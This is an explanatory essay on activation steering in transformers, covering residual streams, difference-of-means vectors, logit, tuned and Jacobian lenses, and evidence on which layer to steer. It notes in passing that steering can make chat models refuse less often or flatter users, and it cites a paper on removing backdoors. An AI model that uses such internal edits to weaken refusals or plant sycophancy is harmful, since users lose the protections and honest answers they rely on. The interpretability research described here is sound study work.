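# Steering the middle layers of a transformer, and why concepts are hard to intercept before they form

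## How a steering vector is added inside a transformer

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to the model's internal state while it runs, without changing the weights or the prompt. Researchers have used it to make chat models refuse more or less often, flatter the user, or talk about weddings. They usually add the vector at a layer near the middle of the network, largely because early experiments worked best there. Whether that is the right place depends on what the layers do, so it helps to follow a single token through them.

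### One token through 32 layers

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a typical design. It first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. An embedding has 1,600 numbers in OpenAI's old GPT-2-XL and 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B. The vector at each token position then passes through the network, and every layer (also called a block) adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. According to *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards several values at once, it holds "the running representation the model uses to choose the next token", which is why editing it changes the output.

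A layer makes its addition in two instalments. The attention part takes in the streams of earlier positions as well as its own, and it is the only place where information moves from one token to another. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then works on each position separately. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from models, sets this out as an equation, which in simplified form is

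hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attnₗ + mlpₗ

where hₗ is the state of one position at the output of layer l. The layers only ever add. The state after fifteen of them is therefore the embedding plus thirty separate contributions, and a vector that a researcher puts in at that point is simply a thirty-first.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the state (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary (about 256,000 in Gemma-2-2B). This produces a raw score for each token, called a logit. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the probabilities sum to one. The model picks its next token from the probabilities at the last position, appends it to the text, and starts again. One run from embedding to logits is called a forward pass.

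### Which state "layer 15" refers to

Papers number the layers differently, and the difference can move an intervention by a layer. Some authors count blocks from 0 and others from 1. Some mean the state that goes into a block and others the state that comes out. The combinations give three different states for "layer 15":

| | State at the block's input | State at the block's output |
|---|---|---|
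| Blocks counted from 0 | after 15 blocks | after 16 blocks |
| Blocks counted from 1 | after 14 blocks | after 15 blocks |

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, count blocks from 0 and add their vector to a block's input. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes h₀ for the embedding and hₗ for the output of block l. Under both conventions, layer 15 is the state after fifteen blocks. The sample code in *Implementing activation steering*, a tutorial for beginners, picks a block by its index in a Python list, which starts at 0, and adds the vector to that block's output, so its layer 15 is the state after sixteen blocks. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds its vector to the output of "the l-th transformer decoder block" with l = 13, which could mean the state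 after thirteen blocks or after fourteen.

An off-by-one error in layer numbering is about 3% of the depth of a 32-layer network and often does no harm, but it can matter. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) plots the internal states of Llama 2 7B Chat on questions about refusing requests. The refusing and complying answers did not form separate groups at layer 9 but did at layer 10, so an off-by-one error would change the layer at which refusal seems to appear. Billa's convention is the easiest to keep straight. In it, hₗ is the state after l blocks, so h₀ is the embedding, h₃₂ is the last state, and layer 15 is at a depth of 15/32, or 47%.

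Within a block, a vector can be added just before the MLP, to the MLP's output, or to the stream once the block has finished. The blog post *pre MLP steering* compares these three options and finds the last the most expressive. Inference-Time Intervention, one of the methods that *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarizes, steers individual attention heads instead. Most of the argument about depth concerns the finished stream, hₗ.

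### Computing the vector and adding it

The procedure starts with contrast pairs. The two texts in a pair are as alike as possible, except that only one shows the concept. Panickssery and her co-authors used multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as flattery or refusal. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends in the answer letter that matches the behaviour and the other in the letter that matches its opposite. The researchers ran both texts through the model, recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer at the position of the answer letter, and subtracted the state without the behaviour from the state with it. The average of these differences over all pairs is the steering vector v. It equals the mean state with the concept minus the mean state without it, so the method is called difference of means. The position can vary. *VIAS*, for instance, averages over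 all the tokens of a response before subtracting.

To steer, one runs the model on a new prompt, stops at the chosen layer, and replaces the state h with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the concept. The forward pass then carries on from h′ as if nothing had happened.

Two dimensions are enough to do the arithmetic. Suppose three contrast pairs leave these (invented) states at layer 15:

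| Pair | With the concept | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (0, 1) | (4, 1) |
| 3 | (5, 0) | (2, 3) | (3, −3) |
| Mean | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |

So v = (3, −1). Pair 2 alone would have given (4, 1), which has the wrong sign on the second coordinate. Panickssery and colleagues say they use hundreds of pairs because of this sort of noise. If a new prompt produces the state h = (1, 1) at layer 15, adding αv changes it to (4, 0) when α = 1, (7, −1) when α = 2, and (−2, 2) when α = −1.

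To see how steering changes the output, suppose that layer 15 is the last layer, that there is no normalization, and that the vocabulary has only two tokens, "great" with the unembedding row (0.5, 0) and "awful" with the row (0, 0.5). Without steering, both logits are 0.5 and each token has a probability of 50%. With α = 1, the logits are 2 and 0, and the probability of "great" rises to 88%. It is 98% with α = 2 and 12% with α = −1. This is a large simplification, because in the real model seventeen more layers process h′ before the unembedding, and their normalization steps can shrink or distort what the researcher added.

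Values of α from different papers are hard to compare, partly because papers may scale the vector differently. The vector (3, −1) has a length of about 3.16. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of divergent response modes in language models, first scales its vector to length one. On that scale, the α of 2 above would be about 6.3. The effect of a given α also depends on which tokens receive the vector. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists four options from earlier research: every prompt token, only the last prompt token, every output token, or all prompt and output tokens. Text breaks down when the steering is too strong, so the paper's experiments set a separate ceiling on α for each option. For the Llama model, the ceiling was 80 for the last prompt token only or the output tokens only, 5 for the whole prompt, and 3 for all tokens.

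### Activation Addition

Earlier researchers had found steering vectors by gradient descent, running a new search for each one. Activation Addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only two forward passes and a subtraction. It uses a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pads the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens. It records the input to layer l for each prompt, subtracts one from the other, and multiplies the difference by α, which Turner and colleagues call the "injection coefficient". This gives one vector for each token of the contrast prompts, and the method adds these vectors at the first few positions of the user's prompt.

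The paper illustrates this with an imaginary model whose residual stream is a single number. The user's prompt is "I love dogs" and the steering prompt is "wedding". Just before layer 6, the stream at "I" holds 20, and adding 36 from the wedding prompt makes it 56. The stream at "dogs" holds 5 at that layer with or without steering. By the end of the network it holds 15 instead of 12, because attention in the later layers has carried the change from the edited positions to a token the researcher did not edit.

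GPT-2-XL, steered with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of affection. The contrast with "Hate" mattered, since "Love" minus an empty prompt, added at layer 10 with a coefficient of 3, left the continuation as hostile as before. Strength also mattered, since a wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 produced barely grammatical text. The researchers printed the most compelling of three completions for each showcase, so these results are demonstrations more than measurements.

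In a smaller experiment, Turner and his co-authors varied the layer a vector came from while always adding it at layer 20. When they recorded the vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20 and added it there with a coefficient of 10, GPT-2-XL became abusive. When they instead used the difference between the bare embeddings of the two words, the text hardly became angrier. A vector from just before layer 2 worked better, though its completions swung between insults and compliments. They concluded that the blocks below layer 20 do most of the computation needed to form a direction that produces anger. That seems plausible, but they point out that states in the earliest layers are much smaller than later ones, so the embedding vector also gave a weaker push. The evidence is also limited to a few sample completions.

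### The logit lens

Pretending that layer 15 is the last layer, as in the arithmetic above, is also a standard way of inspecting a model. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT* and called it the logit lens. To see what it leaves out, write uₖ for everything that layer k adds to the stream and W for the unembedding. The model's real logits, starting from the state at layer 15, are

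logits = W · norm(h₁₅ + u₁₆ + u₁₇ + … + u₃₂)

and the logit lens sets all the later additions to zero:

LogitLens(hₗ) = W · norm(hₗ)

Applying a softmax to the result gives a probability for every token at every layer. The model itself applies no softmax there, and it is debatable what these probabilities measure. In the two-token example, the lens gives "great" and "awful" equal probabilities for the unsteered state (1, 1).

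In some models the lens returns nonsense for much of the network. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show a case from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which it gives no interpretable prediction before layer 21. One reason is that different layers can represent the same feature differently, while the unembedding fits only the last. Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer, a matrix Aₗ and a vector bₗ:

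TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

They train the correction to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. On the same GPT-Neo example, the correction produces sensible predictions well before layer 21.

### Where the vector should go

People often steer a model to prevent an output, such as an insult or a made-up fact, and may want to intervene before the concept forms, at a layer where the model has not yet computed it in that forward pass. This is hard because v is a difference of means, and a difference of means at layer 3 can only contain differences that exist by layer 3. If both groups of examples had the mean (1, 2) there, v would be (0, 0), and no value of α would help. In practice the means always differ because the texts contain different words, but v may then mostly reflect the wording and contain little of the concept. This could explain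 why the anger embeddings failed.

The same paper also reports a contrary result. When Turner et al. tried the wedding vector at one layer after another, it worked even at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL's 48, and became less effective at later layers. Perhaps weddings are an easy case because the topic has its own word, whose embedding already contains most of the information needed for the vector.

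Views differ on which layer should receive the vector. One favours the middle, where the concept is already readable and many layers remain to act on the edit. *From Behavior to Mechanism* adds its vector at layer 40 partly because half the network comes after it. Billa argues that the right layer varies with the concept and is one where the logit lens can already read off the answer, which meant late layers for the facts he tested in Gemma-2-2B. A third view is to intervene earlier, on the tokens from which the model will compute the unwanted concept, before it has done so. *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) may support this view, as it found in three models that edits to the input tokens had the dominant effect through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers.

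## The case for the middle layers

The best argument for steering in the middle layers is that a token's state there holds the topic in a form that no longer depends on the exact wording, and enough layers remain to work the topic into a proper sentence. Suppose a researcher adds a wedding vector to a token's state to make the model talk about weddings. In the first few layers, that state mostly describes the token itself, and the layers that follow are still working out what the words mean. In the last few layers, the state is mostly a prediction of the next token, so the vector can do little more than raise the score of "wedding" as the next word, even where the sentence needs a verb. Researchers began steering in the middle through trial and error, and most of the evidence for this argument came later.

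### How the habit began

Turner and colleagues (2023) treated the layer as a setting to tune, like the steering strength. They reported that the middle layers worked best, as they had expected from Subramani and colleagues (2022) and Mini and colleagues (2023). Their wedding results fit that description rather badly. In a sweep across layers, steering worked best at layer 6 of 48, a depth of 12.5%, where it succeeded more than 90% of the time, against about 2% without steering. When they measured how the wedding vector changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text, they added it at layer 16, a third of the way through the model.

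Two other groups developed steering methods in the same year. Panickssery and colleagues saw refusing and complying answers separate at layer 10 of 32, a depth of 31%, and Zou and colleagues introduced a range of techniques called "representation engineering". Later researchers relied on earlier papers when they chose to steer the middle layers. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) cite Subramani, Turner and Panickssery for the claim that intervening in the middle layers steers a model predictably. They reuse Turner's method for changing sentiment, applying it at layer 17 of 32, and give a reason for changing the steering strength but not for choosing that layer.

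### Four stages of inference

Better evidence about what the layers do came from damaging them. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) took GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers and either deleted one layer, so that the residual stream passed straight over it, or swapped two adjacent layers. They ran the damaged models on text from the Pile, a large training corpus, and compared the next-token probabilities with those of the intact models. They mainly used KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical.

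Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the models' predictions. Swapping the last two layers did the same to Pythia but only limited damage to GPT-2. Deleting or swapping the layers in between did much less harm. Overall, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy without any retraining, and swaps did less harm than deletions. If swapping layers 14 and 15 does so little harm, it probably also matters little which of the two receives a steering vector, although the researchers did not test that.

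They combined these results with measurements of attention and of individual neurons, some of them on Microsoft's Phi models as well, and proposed that every model goes through four stages:

| Stage | Rough position | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on the previous five tokens |
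| Feature engineering | Up to about halfway | Build features of meaning from the context | Classifiers read such features more and more accurately, while the logit lens moves little towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turn those features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens appear and are most common at about 85% depth |
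| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove features that are no longer useful and adjust the model's confidence | Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them |

Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that each kind of token may be processed in its own way. They did no steering themselves, but they cite earlier work on sentiment, truth and simple functions in which steering and patching (copying an internal state from one run into another) had the most effect in the feature-engineering layers. That stage ends about halfway through the network, so their hypothesis supports steering in the first half at least as much as at the exact middle. The largest model they studied had only 6.9 billion parameters, so their 2024 hypothesis needed checking on larger models.

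### One state for several languages

If a middle state represents a concept independently of its wording, a sentence and its translation should produce similar states there. Wu and colleagues tested this in four models with 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. They compared the states at the last token by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Because unrelated sentences can have similar states, they subtracted the average similarity of mismatched pairs at each layer. Translations were more similar than mismatched pairs, most clearly in the middle layers. The same held for arithmetic, where "5+3" was closer to an expression such as "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value.

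They also ran the logit lens on Llama-3 while it read Chinese. Before layer 17, neither the next Chinese word nor its English translation scored better than chance. From layer 17 until layer 31, the English word scored higher than the Chinese one. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, states in the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the text was English. In BLOOM, whose training data were more balanced, neither language dominated, but translations still produced similar states. BLOOM is the most useful case for the argument because it suggests that the layers represent meaning shared across languages and do not simply translate everything into English.

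Similar states could still be a by-product that later layers ignore, so the researchers tested this by steering Spanish and Chinese text with a vector computed from the English words "Good" and "Bad" at layer 17. The English vector generally worked about as well as one computed in the language of the text, and sometimes better. When they pushed Llama-2's Spanish towards negative sentiment, the English vector lowered the sentiment score from 0.144 to 0.097, while the Spanish one lowered it only to 0.143. English words also steered code. Adding the difference between "start" and "end" at layer 17 made Llama-2 turn up to 67% of Python calls of the form range(end) into range(0, end). The researchers call the shared space a "semantic hub", after a similar idea in neuroscience.

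### The Jacobian lens

When the logit lens shows nothing useful at an early layer, the concept may be missing, or the unembedding may not fit that layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by researchers at Anthropic in July 2026, presents a lens that corrects for that mismatch.

It starts from a small nudge. Add a tiny vector δ to the state at layer l and position t and let the forward pass run on. The later layers transform the nudge, attention carries it to later tokens, and the final state at some position t′ changes by roughly Jδ. The matrix J is the Jacobian. Each entry says how much one coordinate of the final state changes per unit of change in one coordinate of the intermediate state. Since J is different for every prompt, the researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts drawn from text like the model's training data, over all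 starting positions t, and over t itself and all positions after it:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

A single prompt mixes what a state generally disposes the model to say with the use that this prompt happens to make of it. Averaging removes most of the second part. The result is one matrix per layer, and it replaces all the remaining layers in the readout:

JLens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

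The logit lens is the special case in which Jₗ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing.

In the earlier two-token example, with the rows (0.5, 0) for "great" and (0, 0.5) for "awful", the logit lens gave a tie for the state (1, 1). Suppose that the later layers, on average, keep both coordinates and also add the second to the first. Then Jₗ turns (1, 1) into (2, 1), the logits become 1 and 0.5, and the J-lens gives "great" a probability of 62%. Pushing the state along a row of W · Jₗ, called a J-lens vector, makes the model on average more likely to output that row's token, now or later. For "great", this direction is (0.5, 0.5) at this layer, while the unembedding alone gives (0.5, 0).

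The Anthropic researchers found that the tuned lens tends to show the answer early and miss the steps in between. Their own lens has only one vector per token, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to write. It also relies on an average linear effect, which can be a poor guide to any single prompt.

### A band from 38% to 92% depth

The researchers applied the lens mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 25 evenly spaced layers renumbered from 0 to 100, so each layer's number is its depth in percent. The readouts were noise in roughly the first third of the model. From about layer 38 they showed abstract words related to what the model was working on, and from about layer 92 they became predictions of the next token.

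In one test, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top token in the lens was "orange" over a range of layers, although the output contained nothing about fruit. In the final layers, the top token was "edly", the rest of the word. This roughly fits the argument for the middle layers.

Several statistics change at the same two boundaries. Before layer 38, the scores in the readout look close to random; after it, they peak sharply on a few tokens. Within the band, the top token tends to stay the same from one position to the next, as one would expect if it reflected a topic rather than individual words. In the last few layers, that persistence fades and the lens's top tokens match the model's actual next token far more often.

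All these statistics come from the lens, so the noise in the first third of the layers could be a fault of the lens itself. The Anthropic researchers admit this, and ran another experiment that does not depend on it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embeddings and shifted it step by step from one country to the other. In the early layers, the state also shifted gradually. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other at a threshold. They repeated this with sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. This is good evidence that something changes at that depth, at least for country names, but earlier layers could still hold usable concepts in a form the lens misses.

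### Edits inside the band

The researchers also edited the model's internal states, usually with a swap, which exchanges the amounts of a state that lie along two J-lens vectors and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers but nowhere in the prompt or the answer, and when the researchers swapped it for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8".

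An experiment on concept vectors is closer to ordinary steering, because its vectors are nearly differences of means. The researchers recorded the model's state after "Tell me about" plus a concept, then subtracted the mean state for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a part built from sixteen J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. With both parts scaled to the same size, the J-lens part put the intended word among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while the remainder did so in 5%. If steering vectors in general are like this, most of each vector may do very little to change which concept the model names.

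Inside the band, the next layer's MLP amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Before the band, it amplified both similarly. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that in some parts of the network about a hundred times as many components connect to these patterns as to ordinary ones. The attention heads that copy them from token to token are mainly in the first half of the band, which would be roughly layers 38 to 65. Switching off the top 1% of these heads reduced the model's rate of correctly reporting an injected concept from 54% to 9%.

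I think these measurements are the strongest support for steering near the middle, because they give a reason why the number of remaining layers should matter. A vector added at 45% depth still passes through most of the amplifying MLPs and copying heads, while one added at 85% comes after nearly all the heads.

The same paper also describes an edit that worked on two tasks but failed on a third. The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its states. When asked for the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was just as readable in its states during that task, but the continuation did not depend on it. Editing a concept in the middle layers can therefore leave behaviour unchanged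 even when the concept is easy to read there.

### Layer 40 of 80

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (August 2026) applies the usual reasoning to a quirk of Llama-3.3-70B. When given a mildly awkward request, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend, the model sometimes asks clarifying questions instead of doing the task. The paper calls this a derail, and it happened on 42 of 100 prompts.

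The study first asked where the coming derail is readable. It trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input, at every fourth layer on the state at the last token of the prompt. With 50% as chance, accuracy was 63% at layer 0 and 74% at layer 20, and it stayed between 83% and 87% from layer 36 to layer 76. Some of this comes from the prompts themselves, since a probe on a much smaller model that had never produced these responses reached 72%. Layer 40 lies in that range and leaves half the network ahead. The study computed its unit-length vector there from 50 of the prompts and steered on the other 50:

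| Steering strength α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that derailed | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The steering worked in both directions and in proportion to the vector's length, and the text stayed fluent even at the extremes. The strongest vectors were about as long as the states they changed, which had a median length of 12.1 at layer 40. In a separate test, removing the direction from all 80 layers cut derails from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction made almost no difference.

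### Does the argument pick out the middle?

The table shows that steering at layer 40 works, but not that layer 40 is the best choice, because the study doesn't report steering at any other single layer. The probe doesn't identify a best layer either, because it did about equally well over half the network. Anthropic's band of layers is even wider. Readability therefore rules out both ends of the network but leaves dozens of layers to choose from.

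The other half of the argument, that many layers should remain, supports steering at the earliest layer where the concept is readable. If a concept is readable from layer 36 and more remaining layers are better, one should steer at layer 36. For abstract concepts in large models, the earliest readable layer seems to lie at a depth of 35–45%, close enough to the middle for steering there to work well. For an easy topic like weddings it may come much sooner, which would fit the early peak in Turner's sweep. On this reading, steering at the middle works because certain concepts happen to become readable near there, and half depth has no special merit.

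Some edits succeeded with very few layers remaining after them. In a sum such as 4 = 1 + 3, Wu and colleagues added a vector at the plus sign to lower the next number by one. At the best strengths, the models wrote the smaller number and then added the difference, as in 4 = 1 + 2 + 1, in more than 90% of cases. The vector was added at layer 25 in Llama-3 (78% depth) and layer 30 in Llama-2 (94% depth). Perhaps a number that the model is about to write needs little further processing. The same may be true of Billa's factual concepts, which also needed late layers. By contrast, Haim and McNamee's result suggests that for much of the network the input tokens matter more than the state most people edit.

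Concepts become available at different depths within a single forward pass. Anthropic researchers gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The right layer can also depend on what the model has to do with a concept. In another test, the model needed the J-lens vectors of earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept and those of late layers to name it.

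## The case for choosing the layer concept by concept

If concepts become available at different depths, no single layer can be right for all of them. The obvious way to find the right layer for a concept is to steer the model at every candidate layer and compare the results, which is called a layer sweep. Sweeps are slow because each layer needs many steered runs. Steering at several layers at once soon creates too many combinations to try, since there are 4,960 ways to choose three layers out of 32. Several groups have therefore looked for measurements of the unsteered model that predict where a steering vector will work.

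The results are good evidence that the best layer depends on the kind of concept. Steering a fact that the model is about to state seems to require a late layer, while steering personality traits and similar behaviours often works near the middle. The evidence that each individual fact or trait needs its own layer is much weaker.

### The Linear Accessibility Profile

The most explicit proposal is the Linear Accessibility Profile, which Billa published in April 2026. It consists of three numbers for each layer, measured on a family of prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of", that each have a known one-token answer.

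The first number is the accuracy of the logit lens, meaning how often it ranks the right answer above every other token in the vocabulary:

A_lin(l) = share of prompts for which the top token of W · norm(hₗ) is the right answer

This needs no training and only one forward pass per prompt. With so many tokens to choose from, chance accuracy is practically zero.

The second number is an estimate of what the lens misses. Billa trains a small neural network f, an MLP with 512 hidden units, to correct the state before the lens is applied:

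A_mlp(l) = the same share, using W · norm(hₗ + f(hₗ))

He trains f on 80% of the prompts, with the right answers as targets, and leaves the unembedding unchanged. The difference A_mlp − A_lin is the probe gap. A large gap is supposed to mean that the state contains the answer in a form the unembedding can't use.

The third number, λ, is the layer's sensitivity. Billa adds ten random nudges to the state, each 1% of its length, and measures how far the logits move per unit of nudge. Steering did almost nothing where λ was high. But λ mostly fell with depth, so the two effects are hard to separate.

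In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, A_lin was zero from layer 0 to layer 15 in all five of Billa's main families. It rose steeply between layers 18 and 24:

| Family | Example | Model's own accuracy | Peak A_lin | Best A_mlp | A_mlp passes 50% | A_lin passes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," | 78% | 71% (layer 24) | 95% | layer 1 | layer 19 |
| Geography | "Paris is the capital of" | 60% | 28% (layer 25) | 100% | layer 7 | layer 22 |
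| Arithmetic | "2 + 5 =" | 66% | 69% (layer 23) | 90% | layer 11 | layer 21 |
| Word transformation | "The opposite of hot is" | 62% | 51% (layer 24) | 65% | layer 19 | layer 18 |
| Analogy | "hot is to cold as big is to" | 72% | 45% (layer 24) | 63% | layer 20 | layer 17 |

For sequences, geography and arithmetic, the answer could be decoded with the MLP ten to eighteen layers earlier than with the logit lens. For word transformations and analogies, both methods worked from about the same depth. A_lin showed the same late rise in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, staying at zero for the first 70–80% of layers.

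### Three regimes

Billa uses the two accuracies to predict whether a difference-of-means vector will work at a given layer:

| | A_lin | A_mlp | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer absent | Low | Low | No steering method works |
| Answer present but not output-aligned | Low | High | Difference of means fails, but a nonlinear method might work |
| Answer output-aligned | High | High | Difference of means works |

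For a concept that is present but not output-aligned, he suggests steering with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break states down into many separate features. He leaves testing this to later work.

A_lin should matter because, if the remaining layers did nothing, adding a vector v to the state would change the logits by roughly W · v. The vector (3, −1) from the earlier two-token example adds 1.5 to the logit of "great" and subtracts 0.5 from that of "awful", so it makes "great" more likely. If v pointed along a third coordinate that neither row of the unembedding used, it would change neither logit. Billa calls this the output-alignment principle. The principle doesn't account for the later layers' effect on the vector, so it should hold best near the end of the network.

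The steering experiments broadly agree with these predictions. For each family, Billa chose one target answer, such as "Spanish" or "November", and computed a difference-of-means vector for it. He then ran the prompts that had other answers, adding the vector at one layer at a time, and measured how much the target's probability changed. At layer 13, the middle of the network, the probability did not change in four of the five families and rose by 0.6 percentage points in the fifth, arithmetic.

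He also steered prompts about London towards "Paris". Steering at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B didn't change the completions, but steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering failed at layer 8 and worked at layer 13. The layer that worked was 81–85% of the way through each model.

Billa's tables contradict his description of two of the five families in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. He describes all five as present but not output-aligned, with an A_mlp above 70% at layer 15. But A_mlp never exceeded 65% on word transformations or 63% on analogies, and it passed 50% only at layers 19 and 20. By his definitions, those answers were closer to absent.

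### What the correlations measure

To compare many concepts on equal terms, Billa built 25 families with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, metal or wood, and dangerous or safe. For the 24 he could use for steering, he compared each concept's highest A_lin with its largest steering effect across all layers. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models.

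Part of the correlation comes from concepts that score zero on both measures. Among families with a peak A_lin above 10%, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in three of the models, but only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B. Each model had nine to fourteen such families. Even and odd numbers are one exception. In Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens found the right answer for them up to 27% of the time, yet steering moved the probability by less than one percentage point. When Billa put the steering vector through the unembedding, more than 13,000 tokens scored higher than "odd".

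These correlations predict which concepts are steerable. The evidence is weaker for predicting which layer to use, which requires comparing layers within a concept. Over all 130 combinations of five families and 26 layers, the rank correlation between A_lin and the steering effect was 0.78. But both quantities grow with depth, as would many others that have nothing to do with concepts. When Billa controlled for the layer number, the correlation fell to 0.51, and for geography alone it was no longer statistically significant.

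Even 0.51 may be too high. The correction assumes that depth has a linear effect, but A_lin and the steering effect both stay flat for most of the network and then jump at roughly the same place in every family. A linear correction can't fully remove the effect of that jump, so depth probably still accounts for some of the 0.51.

A more practical test is whether Billa's method beats a rule that doesn't look at the concept at all. He reports such a rule, which always steers at layer 24. The figures are increases in the target's probability, in percentage points:

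| Family | Best layer in a full sweep | Layer with the highest A_lin | Always layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Word transformation | 24.4 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Analogy | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Arithmetic | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.0 |
| Geography | 8.4 | 8.4 | 6.6 |

The layer with the highest A_lin is almost always the best one to steer, which is impressive for a method that needs no steering. Billa excludes the last layer, where the lens behaves oddly. If it is included, layer 25 has the highest A_lin for geography, and steering there loses nearly the whole effect. But always using layer 24 gives the same result for three families and does only slightly worse for the other two. For these facts in this model, the useful advice is to steer near the end, and choosing the layer fact by fact adds little. Some of the samples are also small. The vectors for word transformations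 came from only four prompts with the target answer, and those for analogies came from only three.

### Nonlinear encoding or a rotation?

Billa interprets the probe gap as a sign that the middle layers encode the answer nonlinearly. A simpler possibility is that they encode it linearly, but along directions the unembedding doesn't use. Suppose a middle layer stores "France" along the second coordinate of the state while the last layer stores it along the first. The logit lens would score zero at the middle layer, but a 90-degree rotation, which is linear, would recover every answer.

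If later layers only rotate the concept into place, they may well rotate an added vector along with it, so a layer with an A_lin of zero could still be a good place to steer. With Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which is a linear correction, concepts were readable from a depth of about 38%.

Billa's main evidence against a rotation is the tuned lens, whose learned matrix can undo a rotation. The lens made answers readable two to five layers earlier, and at layer 22 it raised accuracy on geography from 26% to 70%. So a good part of the gap was linear. Billa attributes the rest to nonlinear encoding.

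The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the tuned lens was trained on general web text to imitate the model's final predictions, while the MLP was trained on prompts of the same family with the right answers as targets. Isolating the effect of nonlinearity would require training a purely linear correction on the same prompts and answers as the MLP. If that correction closed the gap, the encoding would be linear.

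Billa's probe results are weak evidence that early layers contain the answer, whether encoded linearly or in some other form. He trained a logistic regression probe, a linear classifier, and reports an accuracy above 93% at every layer and for every family. He concludes that probe accuracy is a poor guide to steering, because the probe scored well on early layers but steering there did nothing. But if the probe's task was to tell the target answer from all the others, which is how the steering groups were defined, a high score was easy to get. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts have the answer "November", so a probe that always predicted "not November" would be right 98% of the time. For geography, the figure would be 90%.

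Another possibility is that the MLP computes some of the answers itself. It reached 100% on geography, although the model gets only 60% of those prompts right. In the middle layers, the state may contain "Paris" and "capital" but not yet "France", and a network trained on hundreds of such prompts could learn to infer "France" from the other two. The gap would then mark the layers where the state contains the question but the model hasn't yet computed the answer. Definitions of a formed concept differ on how much a probe may compute before its success no longer counts as the model's own.

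### Why traits behave differently

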